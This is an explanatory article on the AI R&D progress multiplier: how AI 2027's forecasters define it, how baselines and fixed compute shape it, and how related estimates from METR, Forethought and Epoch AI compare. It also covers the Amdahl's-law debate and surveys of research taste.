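# The AI R&amp;D progress multiplier: defining and estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

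## What the multiplier measures and how forecasters use it

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI systems speed up AI research. A company that makes as much research progress in one week with AI help as it would in three weeks without it has a multiplier of 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the term in *Takeoff Forecast* (April 2025) for AI 2027, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and pass the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year, and the multiplier determines how fast this happens. Other forecasting models use close equivalents under different names. AI companies and their evaluators also publish speedup figures, some of which measure something other than this multiplier.

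### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, or compute, and partly because researchers find ways to get more capability out of the same compute. This gain in efficiency is called algorithmic progress, or software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland include better training data in it as well as better algorithms.

Effective compute combines both gains by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its training compute and finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result has four times the effective compute it had before. However, judging whether a result is "the same" requires a test of capability, and different tests may give different estimates of how much compute a new method saves. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this problem in its August 2026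 model update. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores, by default instead of effective compute.

Algorithmic progress comes from experiments. A researcher has an idea for a new training method, for example, decides it is worth testing, writes the code, runs the test, reads the results and chooses what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring). People in the field call skill at experiment selection "research taste".

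In their picture of a typical month, most of the company's compute goes to one large training run, and the research teams share the rest as experiment compute. Each team does one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. The teams test successful ideas at larger scale and eventually use them in the large training run. Because experiment compute is limited, a team that learns to write code ten times faster cannot simply run ten times as many experiments.

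Once AI systems do part of this work, they help find better algorithms, which make better AI systems that help find the next algorithms sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because this feedback is fastest there. A company can apply a new algorithm almost at once, whereas a new chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. To predict when AI will reach a given level, a forecaster needs to estimate how much research that will take and how fast the research will go. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the amount of research in human-only years, the time that people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next with a fixed supply of hardware, and they use the multiplier to represent how fast it goes.

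### The exchange rate between weeks

The multiplier compares how fast the leading AI company makes algorithmic progress when it operates as normal, using AI systems to speed up that progress, with how fast it would do so if it couldn't use them for that purpose. The company may not add much compute in either case. If it would take N weeks without AI to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is N. Kokotajlo and Lifland take "without AI" to mean without AI systems from after 2024. The multiplier's value depends on that cut-off and on what else the comparison holds fixed.

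The multiplier compares the speed of a company's AI research with that of a hypothetical company that doesn't use AI in its research. Nobody can observe the hypothetical company, so every value of the multiplier is an estimate, even for a real company today.

Because the definition holds compute nearly fixed, the multiplier is larger than the speedup of AI progress as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute. If that half continues at its old pace while the algorithmic half runs five times as fast, overall progress runs at 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 times the old rate. With a multiplier of 25, it would run at 13 times the old rate, which is close to the result of Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule of thumb of halving high multipliers.

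The multiplier also differs from time saved on tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a multiplier of 5 for an AI system that makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Researchers using it would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to do next, and those steps would take most of the time once coding took almost none.

Such figures are easy to confuse, as a recent case shows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* includes two of METR's numbers, 1.9 and 12.

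The 1.9 is the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, divided by the growth rate before then, when its staff already had AI help. Benchmark scores also reflect training compute as well as algorithms. METR guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but that is a share of the change since 2025 and can't be used to work out how fast Anthropic would move without AI.

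Employees said the company's most capable internal model made them 12 times more productive. METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because individual gains may not produce an equal gain for the company. Both numbers provide some information about the multiplier, but neither is the multiplier itself.

### Four milestones

The system with the hundredfold coding speedup is AI 2027's superhuman coder, or SC. An SC does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition requires that the company, using 5% of its compute, be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and that each agent complete coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The definition does not cover choosing experiments. In the main version of the story, human scientists still set the direction,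 and the SCs carry it out.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard of speed and numbers for the whole job, including research taste. At that stage, the company no longer needs human researchers.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is the milestone above the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as an AI whose skill exceeds the SAR's by twice the gap between the SAR and the company's median researcher. The last milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task, including AI research.

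Their multipliers for these milestones are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. All four are forecasts about systems that did not yet exist, and they based the numbers on small surveys of researchers and guesses about component speedups. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. The numbers are best read as claims that still need support.

### From multiplier to dates

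Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people alone would need about 4 years to get from SC to SAR, if there is any gap between the two. At a constant multiplier of 5, the step would take 4/5 of a year. But AI systems improve along the way, raising the multiplier to 25 by the end, so work that would take people a year takes 1/5 of a year at the start of the step and 1/25 of a year at the end.

Suppose the multiplier rises exponentially as the work advances, so that it is $5 \times 5^{s}$ when a share $s$ of the work is done. The calendar time is the sum of all the small pieces of work, each divided by the multiplier in force at that point:

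$$T = 4\int_0^1 \frac{ds}{5 \times 5^{s}} = \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1 - 1/5}{\ln 5} \approx 0.40 \text{ years.}$$

Four years of human work fit into a little under five months, as if the multiplier had stood at 10 the whole time.

The simulation behind the forecast gives a median of 0.3 years for the same step. Most of the difference comes from a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR, in which case the gap is zero. This lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, which the formula converts to 0.34 years. At the slow end, the formula gives about 0.96 years for the 90th percentile, and the simulation gives 0.95. So the simple formula approximates the simulation fairly well, and it works for the later steps too.

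| Step | Multiplier, start to end | Human-only years (median) | Calendar years by the formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 5 to 25 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 25 to 250 | 19 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 250 to 2,000 | 95 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Taken at face value, the medians add up to 118 years of human research done in under a year. This speedup is the central claim of the takeoff forecast, and almost all of it comes from the multiplier.

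In the formula, calendar time is inversely proportional to the multipliers, so halving the multipliers at both ends of a step doubles its length. With 2.5 and 12.5 instead of 5 and 25, the step from SC to SAR takes 0.8 years. The simulation varies the human-only years but keeps each milestone's multiplier at a single value, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the limitations they had no time to fix. Their ranges are already wide (the 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 human-only years) and would be wider if they included uncertainty about the multipliers. Four professional forecasters they consulted estimated 0.55 years for the step from SC to SAR, with a range from 0 to 2.1.

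Dividing human-only years by a multiplier is valid only when both refer to the same stage of research. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and forecasters have to account for that in the human-only estimate before dividing it. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explains how the AI Futures Project got this wrong in a companion forecast covering the years before SC. The team had assumed that a multiplier of 2 doubles the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as the multiplier lasts.

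His counterexample is an AI system with a multiplier of a million that arrives when algorithms are already close to their theoretical limit. It would make very little progress because there would be little left to find, but it would transform research if someone could bring it back to the present. Because a multiplier compares two versions of a company at the same moment, it doesn't by itself show how this year's pace compares with last year's.

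### From growth models to "uplift"

Forecasters used the idea before it had this name. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive from how much effective compute it might take to train, and included an estimate of future algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 growth model added the effect of AI on that progress. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate a fifth of them. The share of tasks automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers together determine the research input. An equation from growth economics then converts that input into more efficient software, with each further improvement taking more effort than the one before. The model calculates the acceleration from how many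 tasks AI can do, so users don't enter a multiplier. GATE, a 2025 model from the research institute Epoch AI, has a similar structure, with investment driving software research.

AI 2027 instead used the speedup as an input to its simulation, with Kokotajlo and Lifland estimating it directly at each milestone. This let them reason about concrete abilities, such as what a company could do with unlimited fast coders, whereas Davidson had worked with percentages of tasks. However, it also meant that the most influential numbers in the forecast rested on their judgement.

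The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, returned to calculating the speedup. It tracks coding and research taste separately and combines them with experiment compute to get the result. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can replace a company's whole coding staff but is somewhat less capable than an SC. The model also corrects the mistake about diminishing returns. With median settings, it puts SC about five years later than the most similar version of the AI 2027 model. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years, including the effect of the correction, to AI speeding up research less before SC.

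The December 2025 model also uses a new name for the AI R&D progress multiplier, "AI software R&D uplift", or "AI R&D uplift" for short. The newest version, the August 2026 update, keeps that term. Lifland describes it as how much faster software research is going at a given instant because of AI, which is the same quantity as before.

The AI Futures Project's August update also makes heavy use of "coding uplift", the speedup that AI gives to software engineers, and the similar names are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the update is that coding uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20 for an automated coder. AI speeds up research as a whole less than it speeds up coding. By Lifland's recollection on AXRP, even unlimited coding labour would speed up software research only about 15-fold in the group's model if research taste and experiment compute stayed the same.

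## Choosing the no-AI baseline and what to hold fixed

Estimating the multiplier requires imagining a company that does AI research without AI help. One person might picture a lab as it was in 2020, while another might picture the same lab today with its AI tools suddenly unavailable. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle most of the details in an appendix and a few footnotes to their forecast. They admit that their rules look inelegant and ask for better ones, but the rules keep the multiplier from changing for reasons unrelated to how useful AI is.

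### Which AI the imagined company may use

Kokotajlo and Lifland's no-AI baseline still allows AI in what they call a "static role". Researchers may run experiments on AI models, use them to generate training data, and train smaller models on the output of larger ones (distillation). They may not use AI to think of, choose or carry out experiments, or to improve the training process. Under a complete ban, researchers couldn't run a language model to test a new way of training one. Their progress would fall close to zero, and the multiplier would be enormous however little AI had helped.

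Some activities fall on both sides of this line. Suppose a team has a language model write a million practice problems from a recipe that a person designed. The model's role is static, so the imagined company may use a model this way too. If the model also works out that a different recipe would teach more, it is doing a researcher's job, and the imagined company can't use it for that. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to count AI's contribution only to the kind of work that human researchers do now. So when a better model produces better practice problems from the same recipe, both companies benefit and the multiplier stays the same.

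The ban also needs a cut-off date, and the AI 2027 project used three. Its survey of AI company staff asked about the speedup from AI released after 2022. The panel of figures beside the scenario counts AI from after 2023, and the takeoff forecast counts AI from after 2024. A recent cut-off makes the question easier to answer, since people remember working with last year's tools better than working with none. But it also makes the speedup look smaller, and readers who see the number without the date will probably assume the baseline is no AI at all.

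Suppose AI makes research 1.20 times as fast as it would be with no AI, and the AI from before the cut-off date would have made it 1.05 times as fast. Measured against a company that keeps the older AI, the multiplier is 1.20/1.05, or about 1.14, so the reported gain is more than a quarter smaller. The same change of baseline lowers a multiplier of 5 to 4.76, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties in a forecast. The cut-off date therefore matters most for estimates of the present or the recent past, when multipliers are close to 1.

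The choice of cut-off date also matters more if the permitted AI is useful. AI from 2023 gave researchers little help, so AI 2027's three dates probably lead to similar numbers, but a cut-off in 2026 would leave the imagined company with capable coding agents. METR used this kind of baseline in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up the same model-training script.

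Such an experiment can measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. If people were 1.5 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, and twice as fast with Opus 4.6 as with no AI, then they would be three times as fast with Fable 5 as with no AI. The pilot has no group without AI, though, so the factor of 2 would have to come from another source.

### Whose staff and whose compute

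Kokotajlo and Lifland give the imagined company the staff and compute of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027. They project both from past growth, as if nobody had automated any research. To find a rival's multiplier, they would give OpenBrain's projected staff the rival's latest AI systems and compare the staff's progress with what it would be without AI.

The baseline uses a fictional company's staff because a real company could otherwise raise its multiplier by dismissing people. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and a multiplier of 10. Its AI systems become so good that 900 of the researchers add almost nothing, and it lets them go. Its pace with AI barely changes, but the remaining 100 researchers would be slower without AI than the original 1,000, so its multiplier would rise.

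The size of the slowdown depends on how well people can divide research among themselves. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which models progress after AI takes over AI research, uses a median assumption that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel multiplies the pace of software progress by $2^{0.3}$, an increase of about 23%. On that assumption, a tenth of the staff would work at $10^{-0.3}$ times the original pace, or about half. The multiplier would then double from 10 to 20, although the AI is the same and the company's research is no faster. With Forethought's lower and upper bounds for the exponent (0.15 and 0.6), the multiplier would rise to about 14 or 40.

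A delivery of new chips could have a similar effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to make better use of large amounts of compute than people do. If the chips sped up research by 20% without AI and by 60% with it, a multiplier of 10 would rise to 13.3. Giving both sides of the comparison the same projected compute avoids this increase.

The drawback is that the multiplier no longer describes any particular company. If a company has only 100 researchers left and the multiplier is 10, its actual progress is not 10 times what those researchers would achieve without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are unsure about this trade-off and call their rule the least bad solution they found. The rule makes little difference to estimates of the present multiplier, as long as AI has not yet changed how many researchers companies employ. Employees who try to imagine their lab without AI will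 naturally think of their current colleagues, whose number is still close to the trend. If labs start to hire fewer people because AI does the work, estimates made this way will increasingly differ from the multiplier as defined.

The comparison allows compute to grow by only about 1% and the largest training run to be at most 1% bigger. This leaves some room for testing improved algorithms but not for progress through scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the limit may be too strict and that a precise boundary is hard to set.

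They also give any new researchers in the imagined company time to settle in. By the same reasoning, the existing staff should have time to adjust to working without AI. People who have organised their work around AI agents would lose days if the agents disappeared overnight, and a multiplier based on those days would mostly measure the disruption.

### Why a week and a year can give different answers

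The multiplier accounts for limited experiment compute, so it is lower if AI agents spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find, because both companies start the week with the same algorithms and untried ideas, and neither will use up many of those ideas in seven days. Over a year, however, the company with AI gets far ahead and has to look for difficult improvements while the other company still has easy ones left.

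A small model shows how much this can matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard growth model in which the rate of improvement depends on research effort and on how efficient the algorithms already are. A simple version, with invented numbers, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = M\sqrt{A},$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms, starting at 1, and $t$ is time in years. $M$ is 1 without AI and 5 with it. The percentage growth rate is $M/\sqrt{A}$, which falls as the algorithms improve. Solving the equation gives $A = (1 + Mt/2)^2$. After one year, the company without AI has reached an efficiency of 2.25 and the company with AI has reached 12.25.

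| Comparison after one year | Result |
|---|---|
| Years the company without AI would need to reach 12.25 | 5 |
| Ratio of efficiency gains, counted in doublings | 3.1 |
| Ratio of efficiency gains, counted as plain increases | 9 |
| Ratio of percentage growth rates at the end of the year | 2.1 |

All four results describe the same two companies, with the same help from AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they left out diminishing returns partly because the obvious ways to include them are very sensitive to choices such as whether to take the logarithm of the progress measure. Counting doublings means taking the logarithm, and here that choice alone changes the result from 9 to 3.1.

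Comparing times gives 5 because both companies meet the same difficulties in the same order, and one gets through them five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition compares times, so a question to lab staff should too. It is safer to ask "How long would this have taken without AI?" than "How much more did you achieve this year?"

Even in this form, the multiplier can differ depending on whether it is measured over a week or a year. AI systems improve during a real year, so a multiplier of 5 in January may be higher by December. The two companies may also work on different things, and over a long enough period the one with AI may make discoveries that people alone would never make, in which case the company without AI would never catch up, however many years it had.

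The other reason to leave out diminishing returns is that Kokotajlo and Lifland already count them in the human-only years. They did this by intuition for the step from SC to SAR. For the step from SAR to SIAR, they assumed each doubling of all the research done so far raises the AI's research ability by the same factor. They estimated that it takes a total of about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate to reach an AI that matches the company's median researcher. Another 5 years would bring it to SAR and raise the total to 15, or 1.5 times as much.

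The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 to about 34 years, which gives the 19 human-only years in their forecast. If the first gap had taken 10 years instead of 5, the next would have taken 60. These figures grow quickly because each improvement takes more research than the last. A forecaster who also lowered the multiplier for that reason would count the same difficulty twice.

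Cunningham and colleagues also separate the two effects. They measure each with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The first measures how much faster better algorithms are discovered as AI becomes more capable. The second measures how much easier or harder the next improvement is to find, given the efficiency already reached. Whether progress can keep accelerating without more staff or training compute depends on both.

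In the small model, a constant $M$ of 5 isn't enough to make growth accelerate. The company with AI starts the year with efficiency growing at a rate of 5 a year and ends it at 1.4, even though AI makes it five times as productive throughout. For growth to accelerate, $M$ would have to rise faster than $\sqrt{A}$.

### Comparing with the past instead

Instead of using an imagined company as the baseline, a forecaster can compare future progress with past progress. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the pace of software progress from 2020 to 2024. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used the growth of effective compute from 2018 to 2024 in a pilot survey. Both baselines produce numbers that look like multipliers, but they hold different things fixed.

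| Measure | Baseline | Growth in training compute | Ideas getting harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D progress multiplier | The same project without AI, never observed | Almost none | Left out |
| Forethought's speedup | Software progress in 2020–2024 | None after AI takes over research | Partly in the speedup, then a separate parameter |
| METR and Forecasting Research Institute's threshold | Effective compute growth in 2018–2024 | Counted | Counted |

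Forethought considers an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates that software progress would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. To turn this into a forecast, Forethought also needs an estimate of how fast software improved in those years.

Forethought assumes that software doubled every three months. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight or nine months. It shortens this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. It then shortens six months to three because it counts software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI, and it argues that doubling training efficiency is worth more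 than that because it also produces more capable models. With a speedup of 8, the doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days.

People can try to measure the past pace, but their estimates differ widely. A doubling every three months is a 16-fold improvement per year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5-fold per year. The LessWrong post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists an Epoch AI estimate of 2.5- to 2.8-fold per year for training, and another of 40-fold per year for the falling cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance.

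These estimates measure different things, so they don't all contradict each other. But a forecast of "eight times the recent pace" is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which pace. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field, and only the companies have the data.

Converting Forethought's speedup into the AI R&D progress multiplier requires estimating how fast the imagined company would progress with people alone at the future date being considered. The speedup equals the multiplier times that pace, divided by the pace people managed in 2020–2024. If ideas had become so hard to find that people alone would progress at 80% of the old pace, a multiplier of 10 would correspond to a speedup of 8. Forethought expects a slowdown like this because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy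 improvements before AI takes over the research entirely. It gives this as a reason its methods for estimating the speedup may be too aggressive.

In another version of Forethought's model, AI help starts at 10% and grows over five years until AI does all the research. Because this version simulates the use of the easy improvements, Forethought no longer subtracts them in advance, and starts the simulation further from the limits of what software can achieve. The chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of fitting three years into one barely changes, from 56% to 59%. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of that progress to compute, which it holds constant in the simulation, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

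METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about overall progress directly. Their participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The eight AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. The ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting general events, gave 8%.

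Both groups thought that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians came close together, at 20.5% and 18%. They would have learned little from success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

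The sample was small, and METR notes that the experts do not represent the field. Participants also seemed to interpret the question differently. METR's summary may have contributed to this, since it describes a threefold acceleration as making as much progress every year as there was from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Those three years, from 2022 to 2025, only partly overlap with the six years in the formal question. If progress was faster in the later period, the summary's version of a threefold acceleration requires more progress per year than the formal question's.

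This question doesn't involve an imagined company, so a panel could in principle decide in 2029 whether the event happened. But measuring effective compute still requires a hypothetical. METR defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a team using the older algorithms would have had to increase its compute to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt.

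Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold per year. At that rate, it grows a millionfold in six years, and it is impractical to train an old algorithm with a million times the compute to check. To decide when two very different models perform equally well, METR chose a theoretical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. The usual measure, how well a model predicts text, misses the gains from later training, such as the training used for reasoning models.

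Companies could achieve a threefold acceleration with AI research assistants, more human researchers, much larger data centres or some combination, so we could infer little about the cause from the acceleration alone. If compute supplied half of past progress, tripling the overall pace would require software to improve five times as fast as before if compute kept growing at its old pace, or six times as fast if compute stopped growing. These are speedups over the past. The multiplier could be higher or lower, because it depends on how fast people would be progressing without AI by then.

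The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the pilot when discussing how much automated research could speed up AI development, and describes the result as a 20% or 8% chance of fitting six years of progress into two years. A reader could easily mistake these figures for the chance of a multiplier of 3, which the participants did not estimate.

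## Counting better research as faster research

AI can help a company do research faster or do better research. The multiplier covers both, because Kokotajlo and Lifland compare amounts of progress, regardless of which experiments produced it. So an AI system that picks experiments twice as informative as the ones people would have picked raises the multiplier as much as one that halves the time each experiment takes.

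In two hypothetical labs, a team without AI finishes one experiment a week, and the average experiment saves 1% of training compute. At the fast lab, AI writes and debugs the code, and the team finishes two experiments a week with the same average saving. At the selective lab, AI helps choose the experiments, and the team still finishes one a week, but the average saving rises to 2%. Each lab now makes about as much progress in one week as it did in two without AI, so both have a multiplier of 2.

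Timing the staff would show a large change at the fast lab and none at the selective lab, where every step takes as long as before. This is one reason time saved on tasks is a poor measure of the multiplier.

The fast lab runs twice as many experiments on almost the same compute, so it has to make each experiment smaller or waste less compute, while the selective lab runs as many as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect sharply diminishing returns at a company that improves only its speed, because hardware is limited and experiments take time to run. Their high multipliers for later milestones therefore depend on better research taste.

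### Amdahl's law and the forecast's reply

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the steps that don't get faster limit how much faster a whole process can get. If a share $p$ of the time goes to steps that become $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose researchers spend 10% of their time gathering data from people, and AI can't speed this up. If AI makes everything else 10 times as fast, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, research becomes 9.2 times as fast. However much AI speeds up the other work, the overall speedup never reaches 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland had heard several people use this argument against large multipliers, and it would rule out the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 in their forecast.

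They reply that the speed of today's tasks doesn't limit the speed of progress. They imagine an AI system that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. Carrying out experiments takes half of the researchers' time, and automation doesn't speed it up at all, so Amdahl's law limits the gain in speed to 2. The company could still have a multiplier above 2 if the AI chose much better experiments. In a simple model,

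$$\text{multiplier} = \text{gain in speed} \times \text{gain in progress per experiment},$$

and Amdahl's law limits only the gain in speed. If each experiment produced five times as much progress, the multiplier would be 5 even if no step took less time.

The reply is correct about the definition, since the multiplier compares amounts of progress and Amdahl's law is about time. But it shows only that large multipliers are possible in principle. If a tenth of the work stayed at its old speed, research could become at most 10 times faster, so a multiplier of 25 would require each experiment to yield at least 2.5 times as much progress as before. A multiplier of 250 would require at least 25 times as much, and 2,000 at least 200 times. Whether AI can choose experiments that well is an empirical question.

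Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) illustrates how hard this might be with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three, or 1.5 times as many. Even a researcher who chose perfectly and got insights from all ten would get only five times as many as the very good researcher. A larger gain would have to come from more valuable insights or from experiments that need less compute.

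The blogger Steve Newman objected that research is more complicated than a product of two factors. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he listed other work that goes into a new model, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. For example, a company that can't tell good answers from bad ones on subjective tasks will struggle to improve its models at those tasks, however fast the rest of its research is. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them.

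In the comments, Newman gave an example with 200 research activities. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no real help with the last ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the example doesn't fit AI 2027's milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is at least as good as the best people at any activity that would otherwise hold research back, and works 30 times as fast. The last ten activities would then also go 30 times as fast, and progress could be at most 3,000 times as fast.

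Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, but the milestone covers nearly everything people do to produce better models. He withdrew the Amdahl objection for systems that meet the definitions, though he noted that such broad abilities might take longer to develop than he had assumed. The objection still applies to AI systems that can do only part of the work, including today's. Greenblatt agreed that it applies to the superhuman coder but doubted it would change the forecast much.

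Their exchange did not settle how much progress even an excellent researcher can get from a fixed amount of compute. Greenblatt thought that much better taste and flawless execution could make experiments more than 100 times as useful. Newman still found the very high multipliers hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong and he had no strong evidence against them. Greenblatt himself thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its estimates of human-only years somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel when a forecaster divides the years by the multiplier.

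### How well AI chooses experiments now

AI systems are still much better at running experiments than at choosing them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them at choosing goals. Newman and the AI 2027 team had both expected AI to learn the two skills in this order.

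In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one part of this judgement. They had an AI model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair was better.

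The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ±10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. It also treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better taste would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The benchmark can therefore show that a model is approaching human judgement, but not how far a model exceeds it.

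The LessWrong post *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* uses the rate at which papers gather citations, instead of reviewers' opinions, as a stand-in for the quality of their ideas. But citations also depend on factors such as fashion and the authors' fame. Neither benchmark measures how much sooner a lab would reach a given result if it followed the model's choices, which an estimate of the multiplier requires. The post notes that few people have studied how much an improvement in taste would speed up AI research.

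### Eight answers about the best researchers

Without such measurements, Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at how much quality varies among people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times as fast. The median answer was 6.25 times, and for research taste alone it was 3.25 times.

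These answers express research quality in terms of time, as the multiplier does. A factor of 3.25 means that a company whose staff all had median taste would need 3.25 weeks to make the progress it would make in one week if they all had the best taste. If the effects of taste and other skills multiply, the other skills account for a factor of about 1.9 (6.25/3.25). The friends apparently thought that differences in taste mattered more than differences in engineering.

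The eight respondents were friends of the two forecasters, so they are not a representative sample. They may have similar views about AI and may have discussed these questions with the forecasters. Even with eight people picked at random, there would be a 7% chance that the median for all staff lay outside the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. Kokotajlo and Lifland report the medians but not that range.

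The question was also hard to answer from experience, because respondents had to compare two imaginary companies, one where every researcher was as good as the company's best and one where every researcher was of median ability. A real company has a mixture of abilities, so it would gain less than 6.25-fold by raising everyone to the level of its best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this when they use the figure in their forecast. "Best" is also ambiguous. The person who designs the best algorithms may not be the best at running large computing clusters, so respondents may have imagined either a company staffed by copies of one top researcher or one where everybody matched the best person in their own specialty.

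Compute is another source of ambiguity. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the result as a comparison with a fixed compute budget, but their published paraphrase of the question doesn't mention compute. A respondent who forgot that the excellent researchers would have to share the same chips would probably give a higher number.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also base their belief in large differences on conversations with researchers and on pay. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers at leading labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but explains why they might do so even if they were only slightly better. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in reward when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace that person. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and received far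 more attention than the runner-up.

Both conditions hold in AI. A single improvement can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users, and when compute is scarce, hiring more people doesn't make up for choosing experiments poorly. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of costly experiments that competitors haven't run. A tenfold pay gap is therefore weak evidence of a tenfold gap in ability. The pay gap is compatible with the survey's 3.25, but also with a much smaller number. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly.

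Greenblatt guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of the same compute as the median employee, compared with the survey's factor of 3.25. The estimates differ more when forecasters extend the gap beyond the human range. For an AI system that exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, Greenblatt's guess gives a further factor of 10², or 100, while the survey's estimate gives 3.25², or about 11.

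### When progress goes in different directions

Comparing how long two companies take requires no unit of progress if both make the same improvements. But a company with better research taste will often make different ones, and then someone has to judge whether the two sets of improvements are worth the same.

Kokotajlo and Lifland recognise that AI may change which research agendas companies pursue. For instance, once coding takes little effort, they expect companies to do more research that needs little compute, such as building complicated scaffolds (software around a model that helps it use tools and complete long tasks). For simplicity, they ask readers to reduce all such differences to a single dimension.

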